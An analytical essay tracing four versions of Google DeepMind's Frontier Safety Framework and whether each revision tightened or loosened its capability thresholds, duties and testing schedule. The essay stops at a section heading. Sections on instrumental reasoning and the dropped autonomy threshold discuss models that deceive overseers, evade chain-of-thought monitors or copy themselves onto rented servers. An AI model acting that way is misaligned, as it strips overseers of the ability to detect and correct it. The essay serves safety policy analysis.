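# Whether successive revisions strengthened or weakened Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

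## The framework, its four versions and what counts as stronger or weaker

The *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, will detect dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models and what it will do about them. The company published the first version on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times since. The framework mainly covers severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Since April 2026 it has also covered some risks of significant but less severe harm. Google deals with other risks under its general AI Principles.

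Several AI companies have documents of this kind, usually called frontier safety frameworks or frontier safety policies ("frontier" meaning the most capable models). A company cannot be sure what its next model will be able to do, so it names the dangerous abilities in advance, tests for them, and writes down which safeguards follow if the tests find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted a policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

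The framework was voluntary at first. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The exact wording therefore has legal consequences it did not have in 2024, and companies have a reason to prefer wording that is easy to comply with.

### How the framework works

Imagine that Google has just trained a new model, Heron. The steps below follow version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

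Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) are capability thresholds at which a model, without safeguards, may pose heightened risk of severe harm. Google's researchers derived them by identifying the routes through which a model could contribute to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need for each. For example, the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons describes a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

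Before first releasing Heron to people outside Google, the company assesses it against the CCLs. It mainly uses early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities and show how close a model is to a threshold. The testers give Heron the tools, extra computing time and supporting software that a determined user would add, because a model tested without them can look safer than it is.

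Suppose Heron's results fall a little short of the CBRN CCL but pass the alert threshold. This is a result that Google sets below the CCL to buy time: a model that passes it might reach the CCL itself before the next round of tests. (Version 1.0 had the same device as a "pass" condition. The name "alert threshold" dates from version 2.0.)

Passing an alert threshold obliges Google to examine Heron more closely, but does not by itself stop anything. Google's staff, with outside experts "as needed", assess how close Heron is to the CCL and how serious the risk is, then write a response plan. If they judge the risk acceptable and Heron still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Otherwise, the plan will consist mostly of safeguards.

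If the experts conclude that Heron has reached the CCL, Google needs security mitigations, which protect the model's weights from theft or tampering. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run Heron without its safeguards. Google grades this protection using the research organisation RAND's security levels, which run from 1 to 5 according to how capable an attacker the defence should withstand. Google also needs deployment mitigations, which counter harmful use or behaviour of the deployed model. These include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people do with it, closing accounts, verifying users, and paying outsiders who find ways round the defences.

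Google tests these safeguards and estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place. Because Heron has reached a CCL, Google must support the estimate with a safety case, a written argument, open to assessment, that the safeguards have reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal body, identified in version 3.1 only as "the appropriate governance function", then decides whether Google may release Heron. It can consider how widely Google plans to release the model and the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what other available models already pose. If a rival's model is just as capable and less well guarded, Heron's release counts as adding little risk.

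If the answer is no, Google does not release Heron. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model reached a CCL without appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching". She added that Google had not yet reached that point. If the answer is yes, Google releases Heron, watches for incidents, and repeats the full assessment when a later version's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning.

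This procedure mainly covers public release. For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds, the framework requires adequate deployment mitigations only for external deployment. Internal deployment, meaning use by Google's own staff and systems, and further development can proceed without them, though the security condition still applies. Google may also skip the full assessment for a small, restricted release if its governance function accepts the residual risk. Axios reported that the company classes access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as this kind of low-risk release.

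Version 3.1 also contains a threshold below the CCL, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which concerns significant but not severe harm. If Heron had reached only the CBRN TCL, Google would still have had to assess the residual risk and apply proportionate safeguards, but would not have needed a safety case. TCLs are easy to confuse with alert thresholds. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, while a TCL marks a level of capability that matters in its own right. Google DeepMind uses both CCLs and TCLs in practice, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN and for loss of control.

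### The four versions

| Version | Date | Pages | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 7 | Seven CCLs in four domains, with graded levels of security and deployment safeguards |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 9 | A recommended security level for each misuse CCL, a safety-case procedure for deployment, and a first section on models that deceive their overseers |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 16 | A CCL for harmful manipulation, stated criteria for accepting risk, and safety cases for some large internal deployments |
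| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 20 | TCLs, a higher security level for the misuse CCLs, a governance section and a glossary |

Google DeepMind lists the same four versions on its website. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, Rijo (2026) found that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026, and no later version had appeared by early December.

The version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Version 3.1 is numbered as a minor update, but it added a new class of thresholds.

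### Seven tests of strength

A safety framework is a set of limits that a company places on itself, so it makes sense to measure its strength by how much it would constrain the company when complying means giving up something valuable. A framework can be stronger in this sense without being wiser. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) pointed out in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that heavier safeguards may slow innovation and make useful capabilities less accessible, and a demanding rule can also target the wrong thing. Readers can work out from the texts whether a revision tightened or loosened the limits, and this is worth settling before asking whether the change was a good idea.

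The tests below measure how much each part of the framework demands. METR lists nine standard parts, among them capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting and accountability, and records which companies' policies include each. This is useful for comparing companies but not much help in judging revisions. METR credits Google DeepMind's version 3.0 with all nine parts, and would have done so even if the terms had been considerably looser, because a halting condition with many exceptions still counts as one.

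| Test | Question | Example of a strengthening change |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which kinds of harm fall within the framework? | The company adds a new risk domain |
| Threshold height | How capable must a model be before it counts as dangerous? | The threshold moves down, so duties begin earlier |
| Trigger | What sets a duty in motion: a test result, a date, a planned release, someone's judgment? | A fixed testing date replaces "regularly" |
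| Action | What must the company then do? | Withholding the model replaces studying it further |
| Binding force | Does the wording commit the company or express an intention? | "Will" replaces "may" or "aim to" |
| Discretion | How much does the company decide for itself in applying the rule? | A stated standard replaces "appropriate" |
| Checkability | Could an outsider tell whether the company complied? | The company undertakes to publish the result |

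Binding force and discretion are the pair most easily confused. King's remark to Axios shows the difference. "We would not be launching" is firm, but it applies only in the absence of "appropriate mitigations", and Google decides what is appropriate. Version 3.1 similarly allows external deployment of a model that has reached a misuse threshold "only after" the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. That requirement is binding, but it leaves a great deal of discretion because the governance function belongs to Google. The rule is not a guarantee, but it isn't empty either, since somebody has to make the finding and could refuse to.

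A lower threshold is stronger, other things being equal. Often they are not, because a company that sets a threshold very low will be tempted to attach light duties to it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, defended narrower CCL definitions by arguing that they single out the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. That argument is reasonable if the treatment does become more rigorous, so a change in threshold height has to be assessed together with the action the threshold triggers.

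The same goes for coverage. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes CCLs for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its operators' wishes, but the company calls them illustrative and ties no risk acceptance criteria to them, so including them requires very little of it. Their inclusion still strengthens the framework somewhat, because it publicly commits Google to the view that the risk deserves a threshold, but a threshold with a duty attached would strengthen it much more.

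Scoring a revision by counting the tests on which it strengthens or weakens the framework would be a mistake, because the tests depend on one another. A large loss on the test for discretion or binding force can cancel gains on all the others.

### An invented clause

Take a clause that appears in no real framework:

> Every three months, we will test whether our best model can help an amateur make a known pathogen. If it can, we will not release it until an outside laboratory confirms that its safeguards hold.

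A year later the imaginary company revises it:

> Throughout each model's life, we will assess its ability to help anyone, amateur or expert, prepare a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. If it shows such an ability, we will release it only after the responsible internal committee has considered the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release, the record of past misuse and the protections on comparable models from other companies, and has found the remaining risk acceptable.

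The new clause is clearly broader, covering four kinds of weapon instead of one, any user instead of one kind, and every model instead of one. The threshold also looks lower, because helping to prepare an attack takes less capability than getting an amateur all the way to a pathogen. This gain is uncertain, though, because the company now decides how much help counts as "such an ability". Under both clauses the company "will" test and "will" hold back the release, so they are equally binding.

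The trigger is weaker because "throughout the life of each model" contains no date that the company could miss, although it sounds more thorough than every three months. The action looks the same, since the model still stays in until somebody approves it, but approval now comes from a committee of the company's own staff instead of an outside laboratory. The company therefore has much more discretion. Each of the four considerations is sensible on its own, but each also gives the committee another possible reason to approve. Outsiders can now check almost nothing. Under the old clause, a journalist could have asked the company for the date of its last test and the name of the laboratory, but the new clause requires no comparable details.

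Whether the revised clause is weaker depends on the reader's main concern. Someone who mainly fears a chemical attack might say it isn't, because the old clause did nothing about that risk. Someone who worries about how the company will behave when a rival's launch is a week away would find it hard to agree. A clause of this kind matters most in that situation, and the wider coverage then depends entirely on a committee that answers to the people who want to launch. On that view, the revision is a net loss, even though it covers more risks and models and takes more factors into account.

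The revised clause is also nearly twice as long. The real framework has almost tripled, from 7 pages to 20, but length alone doesn't show whether it became stronger or weaker. Some of the added text makes the rules clearer. The glossary in version 3.1 defines a high-risk internal deployment and gives examples, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Without a definition, nobody outside Google could tell which uses the rule covers. Other additions are less useful. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covered governance in two sentences that named three internal councils, while version 3.1 has a full section on governance that names none. The *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review, which judges the update an improvement overall, calls that section "thin" and notes that it doesn't say who can block a deployment.

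## Capability thresholds added, dropped and redefined

Google has dropped, merged and added capability thresholds over the four versions of the framework, though all four happen to contain seven. None of the thresholds from May 2024 keeps its original wording. Most of the framework applies only to models that reach a threshold. Since version 3.0, Google has deemed the severe risk from any other model acceptable, and it does not have to make a safety case for such a model, however strict the rules on safety cases are.

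The table paraphrases every threshold. "Uplift" is Google's word for the extra ability people gain from a model. Each entry is a CCL unless marked as a TCL.

| Threshold | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquires resources by itself and uses them to run and sustain more copies on rented hardware | None | None | None |
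| Biology: amateurs (all CBRN weapons from 2.0) | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor, who becomes substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event | Gives low to medium resourced actors uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Same as 3.0 |
| Biology: experts | Significantly enables someone with a PhD or more to develop novel biological threats | None | None | None |
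| CBRN TCL | None | None | None | Uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber: automation | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations | None | None |
| Cyber: assistance | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Same as 3.0 |
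| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale (exploratory) | Same as 3.0 |
| AI research: acceleration | Could significantly speed up research, e.g. triple the pace of algorithmic progress | Can speed up, or has sped up, AI progress substantially, e.g. to twice 2020–2024 rates | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially from historical rates | Same as 3.0 |
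| AI research: automation | Could automate all AI research and development at a fraction of human labour costs | Can do so at a competitive cost | Can automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Same as 3.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning, level 1 | None | Enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Same, but "illustrative" | Same ability, now a TCL |
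| Instrumental reasoning, level 2 | None | The same doubt remains even when Google monitors the model's reasoning | Same, but "illustrative" | None |

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind expected to add thresholds in new domains and at higher levels within the existing ones. Later versions added new domains but few higher levels, and every CCL in version 3.1 is still labelled "level 1".

### Biological and other weapons

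Google had separate reasons in 2024 for its amateur and expert thresholds. Many known biological agents are out of an amateur's reach only because the amateur does not know how harmful they are or how to obtain and use them. A model that supplies that knowledge increases the number of people who could carry out an attack. An expert may already have it, so Google worried that a model would help with something new, such as an enhanced version of one of the few agents that could cause exceptional harm. For the expert threshold, Google mentioned accidents as well as attacks.

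Version 2.0 replaced both biological thresholds with a single CBRN threshold, which extended coverage to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024, Google had named these as candidates for the framework and was already testing its models for such risks outside it.

There was no longer a threshold for experts working on a novel agent. The new threshold concerned a "low-resourced actor" whom the model helps with dual-use scientific protocols, meaning laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. Because the wording refers to resources rather than training, a lone virologist with a small budget might still qualify, but one in a well-equipped laboratory would not, despite seeming more likely to succeed in making a new agent. Version 3.0 extended the group to "low to medium resourced actors", which probably covers some of these better-equipped experts again.

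Google DeepMind also changed the baseline it uses to judge how much a model helps a would-be attacker. In 2024 the baseline was what an amateur could do by "other means", which could include a rival's chatbot. Since February 2025 it has been what the attacker could do without generative AI. This is stricter, because a model can still reach the CCL even if it helps no more than every other chatbot on the market. Google DeepMind considers rival products later, when it weighs marginal risk, but by then it is already required to make a safety case.

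The rewording in version 3.0 is harder to assess. A model now reaches the CCL if it gives these actors uplift "in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework does not describe the scenarios or define "severe". In risk analysis, expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, but the full phrase can be read in at least two ways.

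Suppose "severe" means a thousand deaths or more, and a model raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000 people from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. This adds two expected deaths a year. If that increase must itself be severe, the model falls far short of the threshold. If the model only has to make a severe attack more likely, it has reached the threshold, as has almost any model that knows some biology. Google presumably means something in between. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give threat actors "meaningful uplift", which excludes trivial help but doesn't specify how much help is meaningful.

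The old phrase, a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", was not precise either, but an outside biologist could have tested a model and argued about whether it met that description. To argue about whether a model meets the new description, the biologist would also need Google's scenarios and its estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

### The CBRN TCL, and where "significant" ends

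Version 3.1 kept the CBRN CCL unchanged and added a TCL below it. Under version 3.0, a model that could help someone release a toxic gas in one building but not start an epidemic could have fallen below every threshold, and Google would not have had to assess it further. Under version 3.1, it should at least reach the TCL. In a note added to their post in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues described TCLs as a way to find and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the change for the same reason and suggests that other companies consider it.

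Version 3.1 does not define the point at which significant harm becomes severe, so Google decides whether the toxic-gas model belongs at the TCL or the CCL. The glossary uses "significant" for TCLs and "severe" for CCLs but defines neither word. Ten deaths might be significant and a thousand severe, or the line might be somewhere else. The review calls for a clearer distinction, which matters because Google needs a safety case and recommends a specific level of security only at the CCL.

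The review is not quite right to treat this adjective as the only difference between the CBRN thresholds. The CCL is about additional expected harm, while the TCL is about a "material risk" of attacks that could do harm. "Material" is another term that Google has to interpret.

A middle category may also change how staff judge hard cases. Before April 2026, staff who were unsure about a model's chemistry results had to declare a CCL or nothing. They can now declare a TCL, which looks responsible and is less burdensome for the company. Some models that would have counted as critical may be given a TCL instead, while others that would have had nothing declared will get an assessment. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. On paper, though, the TCL only adds duties, so it makes the framework stronger.

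Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any TCL or CCL.

### Cyberattacks

The 2024 cyber thresholds covered very different attacks. The automation threshold concerned attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind pointed out that people with little expertise can already break into these organisations, so the danger was that a model would make such attacks much cheaper and allow them at scale. Version 2.0 lowered this threshold by treating full automation as just one example of a drastic cut in cost, so a model that left a few steps to a human could also meet it.

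Version 3.0 has no such threshold, and Google gave no reason in the text. A model that could run thousands of ransomware attacks on schools, dentists and small manufacturers would have reached a CCL under the 2024 and February 2025 versions. Under version 3.0, published in September 2025, it reaches one only if the attacks count as "high impact" and the added harm as severe. Version 2.0 gave examples of high-impact attacks: stealing or deleting sensitive information at well-defended organisations, disrupting their key systems, or causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. Version 3.0 omits these examples, so Google could in principle add up many small attacks and call the total high impact. It is not obliged to, so removing the separate threshold narrows the framework's coverage.

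The assistance threshold originally covered models that could help an amateur disrupt something like a power grid. Version 2.0 dropped the reference to amateurs and instead covered models that cut the total money and effort needed for a high-impact attack by an order of magnitude, compared with using 2024's AI tools. This was probably the most measurable threshold Google has published, because a security firm could estimate what an attack would cost a competent team with the older tools and with the new model, then calculate the ratio.

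In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced the tenfold test with a test of whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The word "sufficient" adds nothing, since any uplift that leads to the harm is sufficient. The new threshold is stricter in one respect, because Google now compares the model with a world without generative AI, so the help that 2024's tools already gave also counts. Because version 3.0 gives no number, nobody can say how much stricter this makes the threshold.

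### Harmful manipulation

This threshold first appeared in version 3.0. It covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and so add expected harm at severe scale. The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, so the threshold would cover a chatbot that talks its users into something but probably not a model that writes propaganda for someone else to post, although propaganda may be the more familiar worry.

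Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Unlike the misalignment thresholds in version 3.0, which Google also called exploratory, it comes with the same duties as the other misuse CCLs, including a safety case before external release. Google also seems to take the testing seriously. Judging by its contents list, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about eleven pages assessing the model against the manipulation CCL, compared with about five for CBRN and two for cyber. The threshold does extend the framework's coverage, although the phrase "identified high stakes contexts" lets Google choose which contexts to assess.

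### AI research

The framework has had thresholds for models that speed up AI research since the start, because such models could bring all the other dangerous capabilities closer. In version 1.0, the lower threshold covered a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory if deployed widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same performance from less computing power). Version 2.0 changed the example to doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole.

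Two is less than three, but this did not necessarily lower the threshold, because AI progress also comes from more computing power and data. Suppose that better algorithms account for a share *a* of all progress, that the contributions simply add up, and that only the algorithmic part speeds up. Tripling that part multiplies overall progress by

(1 − *a*) + 3*a* = 1 + 2*a*

If *a* is one half, the result is 2 and the thresholds are equally high. Version 2.0 is stricter if algorithms account for a larger share, because a model then reaches the doubling first, and version 1.0 is stricter if they account for a smaller one. Google gave no figure for this share and offered the numbers in both thresholds only as examples. The clearer improvement in version 2.0 was its fixed baseline of 2020–2024 rates.

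Version 3.0 sets no numerical threshold for acceleration, and the baseline is "historical rates", which could mean any period. If that period includes recent years, each acceleration raises the baseline that the next model has to exceed.

A change of verb matters more than either of these. In 2024 the threshold covered a model that "could" accelerate research, and in version 2.0 one that "can or has been used to" do so. Since September 2025 it has covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development. A CCL is supposed to describe what a model can do, but this one now describes what a model has already been used to do. Read literally, it excludes any newly trained model, however capable, because nobody has used that model yet.

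The new wording also weakens a safeguard introduced in the same revision. Version 3.0 requires a safety case before any large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached a research CCL. But large-scale internal use is what would produce the acceleration, so on a literal reading Google has to justify that use only after it has had the effect the safety case should have examined.

Google DeepMind has partly answered this by explaining that, for most risks, it has to allow for outsiders who work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than Google into speeding up AI research, so it can look at its own rate of progress as well as at test results. This is a good argument for measuring acceleration in practice, since a model may do well on research tests without speeding up a laboratory's research. Google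 can also use such evidence to set an earlier alert threshold, and in version 3.0 it committed to determining whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, which allows for a forecast. But Google did not have to delete "can" to do any of this, because version 2.0 already accepted both kinds of evidence.

In its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. Under version 2.0, a reader could at least have asked how the measured speed-up compared with 2x.

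The automation threshold has moved the other way. In 2024 a model had to automate all of AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs". Google added that this might bring hyperbolic growth, in which progress speeds up further progress. From version 2.0 the cost only had to be competitive, which a model would achieve sooner, even though Google compares it with humans who have AI tools. Version 3.0 requires a model to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", rather than all of AI research and development. The threshold fell a long way if "any" means a single team, whichever it is, but stayed roughly where it was if it means every team. Google can check the new version against its own staff and budgets, but outsiders would struggle to.

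### Why autonomy went

The autonomy threshold covered a model that can acquire resources, rent computers and keep more copies of itself running on them. In 2024 Google DeepMind thought such a model could pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks" if misused, because a lack of resources would not limit it.

Google DeepMind announced the removal nine months later in a footnote to version 2.0. It argued that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. Its threat models suggested that misuse required no heightened deployment mitigations and that security at RAND level 2 would be adequate.

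The claim about misalignment is hard to reconcile with version 1.0, in which Google defined autonomy as a misuse risk and listed misaligned AI separately, as future work. The thresholds that replaced autonomy also cover different abilities, namely stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). A model that openly copies itself between servers on a criminal's instructions needs very little of either, and a model that deceives its overseers may still be unable to pay for the servers it would need to copy itself.

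The point about security does not support removal, because Version 2.0 recommended the same security level (2) for its CBRN threshold and both of its cyber thresholds, and Google kept all three. The case for removal therefore depends on the finding that no extra deployment safeguards were needed, and the framework does not include the threat models behind that finding. The finding could well be correct, since a model running copies of itself harms nobody directly, and one that used its copies to hack or build weapons might reach another CCL. But this argument would have applied equally well in May 2024.

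The justification for removing the self-replication threshold also weakened in September 2025, when Google made the misalignment thresholds, which were supposed to cover the risk, merely illustrative. For the next seven months, the framework had no operative threshold for a model that replicates itself, unless that model also reached some other CCL. The framework also lost a threshold that was fairly easy to test, since testers can watch whether a model manages to rent a machine and start a copy.

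### Models that undermine human control

Instrumental reasoning is working out the means to an end, which for an AI system might include hiding something from its overseers. Version 2.0 introduced two levels of this capability, based on whether oversight would still work. At level 1, a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At level 2, this monitoring is no longer enough, and Google described the remedy as future work.

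Google DeepMind proposed a usable test for level 2, called "control evaluations", in which a group playing the attacker (a red team) checks whether the monitor would catch a model that was trying to do harm. Google would consider the model to have reached level 2 once the monitor could no longer pass this test.

Version 3.0 kept both definitions but called them "illustrative only". It left out the passage on control evaluations and changed the wording on monitoring to "may be applied". Flynn and colleagues presented the same revision as an expansion of the framework's approach to misalignment. They were partly right, because safety cases for the research CCLs now had to consider misalignment, including in models that Google uses internally on a large scale. But the framework no longer set a binding threshold for a stealthy model that had not accelerated AI research.

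Version 3.1 restored level 1, almost word for word, as the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, but moved it from severe harm to the lower category of significant harm. That is an odd category for "significantly undermining human control", although Google DeepMind explains that misalignment risks only begin to arise at this level and may become severe at the research CCLs. The change still strengthened the threshold in practice, because it again imposes duties on Google. Google will periodically assess the residual risk, and its governance function must accept that risk before external release or high-risk internal use. One way to satisfy the criteria is to judge the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that misaligned behaviour would require.

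The *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold. This criticism is fair, but the wording is demanding in one respect. A model reaches the threshold when Google "cannot rule out" the danger, so a lack of evidence should count against the model. How strict this is depends on how readily Google's staff rule out the danger.

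Google dropped Level 2, so the framework no longer marks the point at which Google's main defence against a deceptive model stops working. No safeguard was lost, because Google never had a remedy for Level 2, and the periodic assessments can still take failing monitors into account.

### One model under four versions

Take Heron again, the imaginary model, and give it these abilities on the day Google finishes training it:

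- It can carry out complete ransomware attacks on small, poorly defended firms without human help, at a twentieth of the usual cost.
- It cuts the cost of a serious attack on a power grid to $100,000 for a skilled team. The same attack costs $500,000 with 2024's AI tools and $1 million with no generative AI. Amateurs still fail even with Heron's help.
- If Google's researchers used it widely, it would triple the pace of algorithmic progress and double AI progress overall, compared with 2020–2024. Nobody has used it yet.

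| Ability | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on small firms | Reached | Reached | No separate threshold |
| Attack on a power grid | Not reached, because amateurs still fail | Not reached, because the saving is fivefold and not tenfold | Depends on Google's estimate of harm |
| Faster AI research | Reached | Reached | Not reached until Heron has been used |

Heron reaches two CCLs under each of the first two versions but may reach none under the later ones. The power-grid result is uncertain because, although the saving is tenfold against the new baseline, the threshold depends on whether Google expects severe harm to follow. The research threshold would probably apply after a few months of heavy use, unless Google decided that a doubling was not "substantial". Version 3.1 gives the same results as 3.0 because it has no cyber TCL, although Google DeepMind says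 it may add TCLs for other risks.

If Heron's only dangerous capability were manipulation, versions 1.0 and 2.0 would not cover it, but the later versions could. If it could help only with a small chemical attack, version 3.1 might be the only version to require anything. In the example, the bar is higher for cyber and research capabilities, for which Google also removed numbers.

### Tracking harm or fixing a line

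There is a decent case for the vaguer definitions, because the aim is to prevent harm and a cost ratio is a poor guide to it. Making an attack ten times cheaper may change nothing if nobody wants to carry it out, while making a common attack three times cheaper could be disastrous. In version 2.0, Google called its earlier thresholds conservative and said it was "not clear to what extent" they might translate into real harm. To address this, it wrote the harm into the definitions in version 3.0.

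Evidence from biology gives this some support. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which covers eight AI laboratories, found that models quickly reach the top scores on publicly described tests and that the implications for actual biological risk are uncertain. It quotes Anthropic, which applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the risk. If high scores are such weak evidence of actual risk, a threshold based on them would not be much use.

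None of Google's thresholds was ever a test score, and Google has to run tests however it defines its thresholds. Defining a threshold by harm adds a step without improving the tests. Somebody must use the results to estimate how many people would try an attack, how many would succeed and how well society would cope. Each of these is harder to estimate than the model's ability, and the person estimating can be too optimistic about any of them.

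The new definitions also deliberately made the thresholds harder to reach, at least in part. If the old thresholds were conservative, some models would have reached them without being likely to cause severe harm. Those models don't meet the harm-based definitions, as Flynn and colleagues more or less acknowledged in defending the narrower wording. The stricter cyber baseline strengthens the framework, but probably not enough to make up for a missing threshold and a missing number.

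Expected harm depends on the world as well as the model, so if companies improve their cyber defences, the same model can drop below the CCL without anyone revising the framework. This helps the CCL track harm but weakens it as a commitment, because the point of naming a threshold in advance is to stop a company from reconsidering it when a valuable model arrives. An optimistic judgement that misuse is unlikely could also count twice, first when Google asks whether the model has reached the CCL and again when it assesses the residual risk.

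The harm-based definitions are probably better for an honest, careful assessor but worse for holding a company to its commitments. Google could have had both advantages by keeping "additional expected harm at severe scale", roughly defining "severe", and retaining the tenfold saving as an example. It had already drafted one threshold this way in version 2.0, where "e.g. 2x" did not commit anyone to an exact figure but gave outsiders something to measure against.

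## When models are tested

A threshold has no effect until somebody tests a model against it. If the test comes late, Google's staff may already have used a dangerous model for months, or a thief may have copied it. Each version of the framework describes the timing of the tests differently, and only version 1.0 gives numbers.

### Sixfold compute and three months

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute expresses a model's performance as a single number that combines its size, training data, computing power and the quality of its algorithms. It is calculated with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from such inputs. Fine-tuning is further training after the main run, for example to make a model follow instructions.

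Better algorithms therefore count as extra computing power. If Google triples the computing power and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold (3 × 2). Google roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure makes sense if computing power is proportional to model size times data and both grow equally, since √6 is about 2.45.

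Suppose Google has tested the predecessor of Heron, the imaginary model, and sets its effective compute at 1. Heron's main training run lasts 100 days, and its effective compute rises by 0.2 each day to reach 20. A test is due on day 30, when Heron reaches 6. The next would be due at 36, which Heron never reaches. Google then fine-tunes Heron for five months and releases it. One test is due after three months of fine-tuning and another after six, a month after the release.

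Google would have tested Heron twice, but never in the form released to the public. Version 1.0 of the framework relied on a safety buffer instead of requiring a test at release.

### How the buffer works

Google wanted to be confident that its early warning evaluations would flag a model before it was close enough to reach the critical capability level (CCL) with a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning.

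Call a model's effective compute at the time of a test *C*, and the level at which it would reach the CCL *K*. If the test gives no warning, the model should still be more than a factor of six away:

*C* < *K*/6, and so 6*C* < *K*

The next test comes at 6*C*, before the model can reach the CCL. If Heron would reach the CCL at 18, for example, any test at 3 or above has to set off the warning. The test on day 30 sets it off, and Google has until day 90 to prepare.

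This depends on a forecast, because Google has to estimate *K* before any model has reached it. The two intervals also leave a gap where they meet. Suppose the CCL is at 40. The test on day 30 may give no warning, and Heron finishes its main run at 20. If three months of fine-tuning are equivalent to another doubling, Heron reaches the CCL just as Google tests it again. A test at the end of the main run would have closed the gap, but the intervals did not require one.

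Google DeepMind dropped both intervals in version 2.0, at about the time it had aimed to have the framework in operation. It now intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", test any that might show an exceptional jump in capabilities and, "where appropriate", assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training. Making this assessment before training was a useful idea, but later versions don't mention it specifically.

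Removing the intervals also weakened the buffer, because its size depended on them. If the next round of tests has no date, nobody outside Google can work out how early an alert needs to be. Regular testing could mean monthly tests with a small buffer or yearly tests with a large one. Google may well have kept an interval internally, but it no longer publicly committed to one.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 did not restore a number. The glossary in version 3.1 puts alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of six. A small buffer is fine if tests are frequent, but Google doesn't promise frequent tests. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model can reach a TCL without an earlier alert.

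Google also allows for errors in its tests. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and evaluations. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it applies safeguards accordingly. These precautions reduce the risk from inaccurate tests but don't address the risk of testing too late.

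### Testing at release

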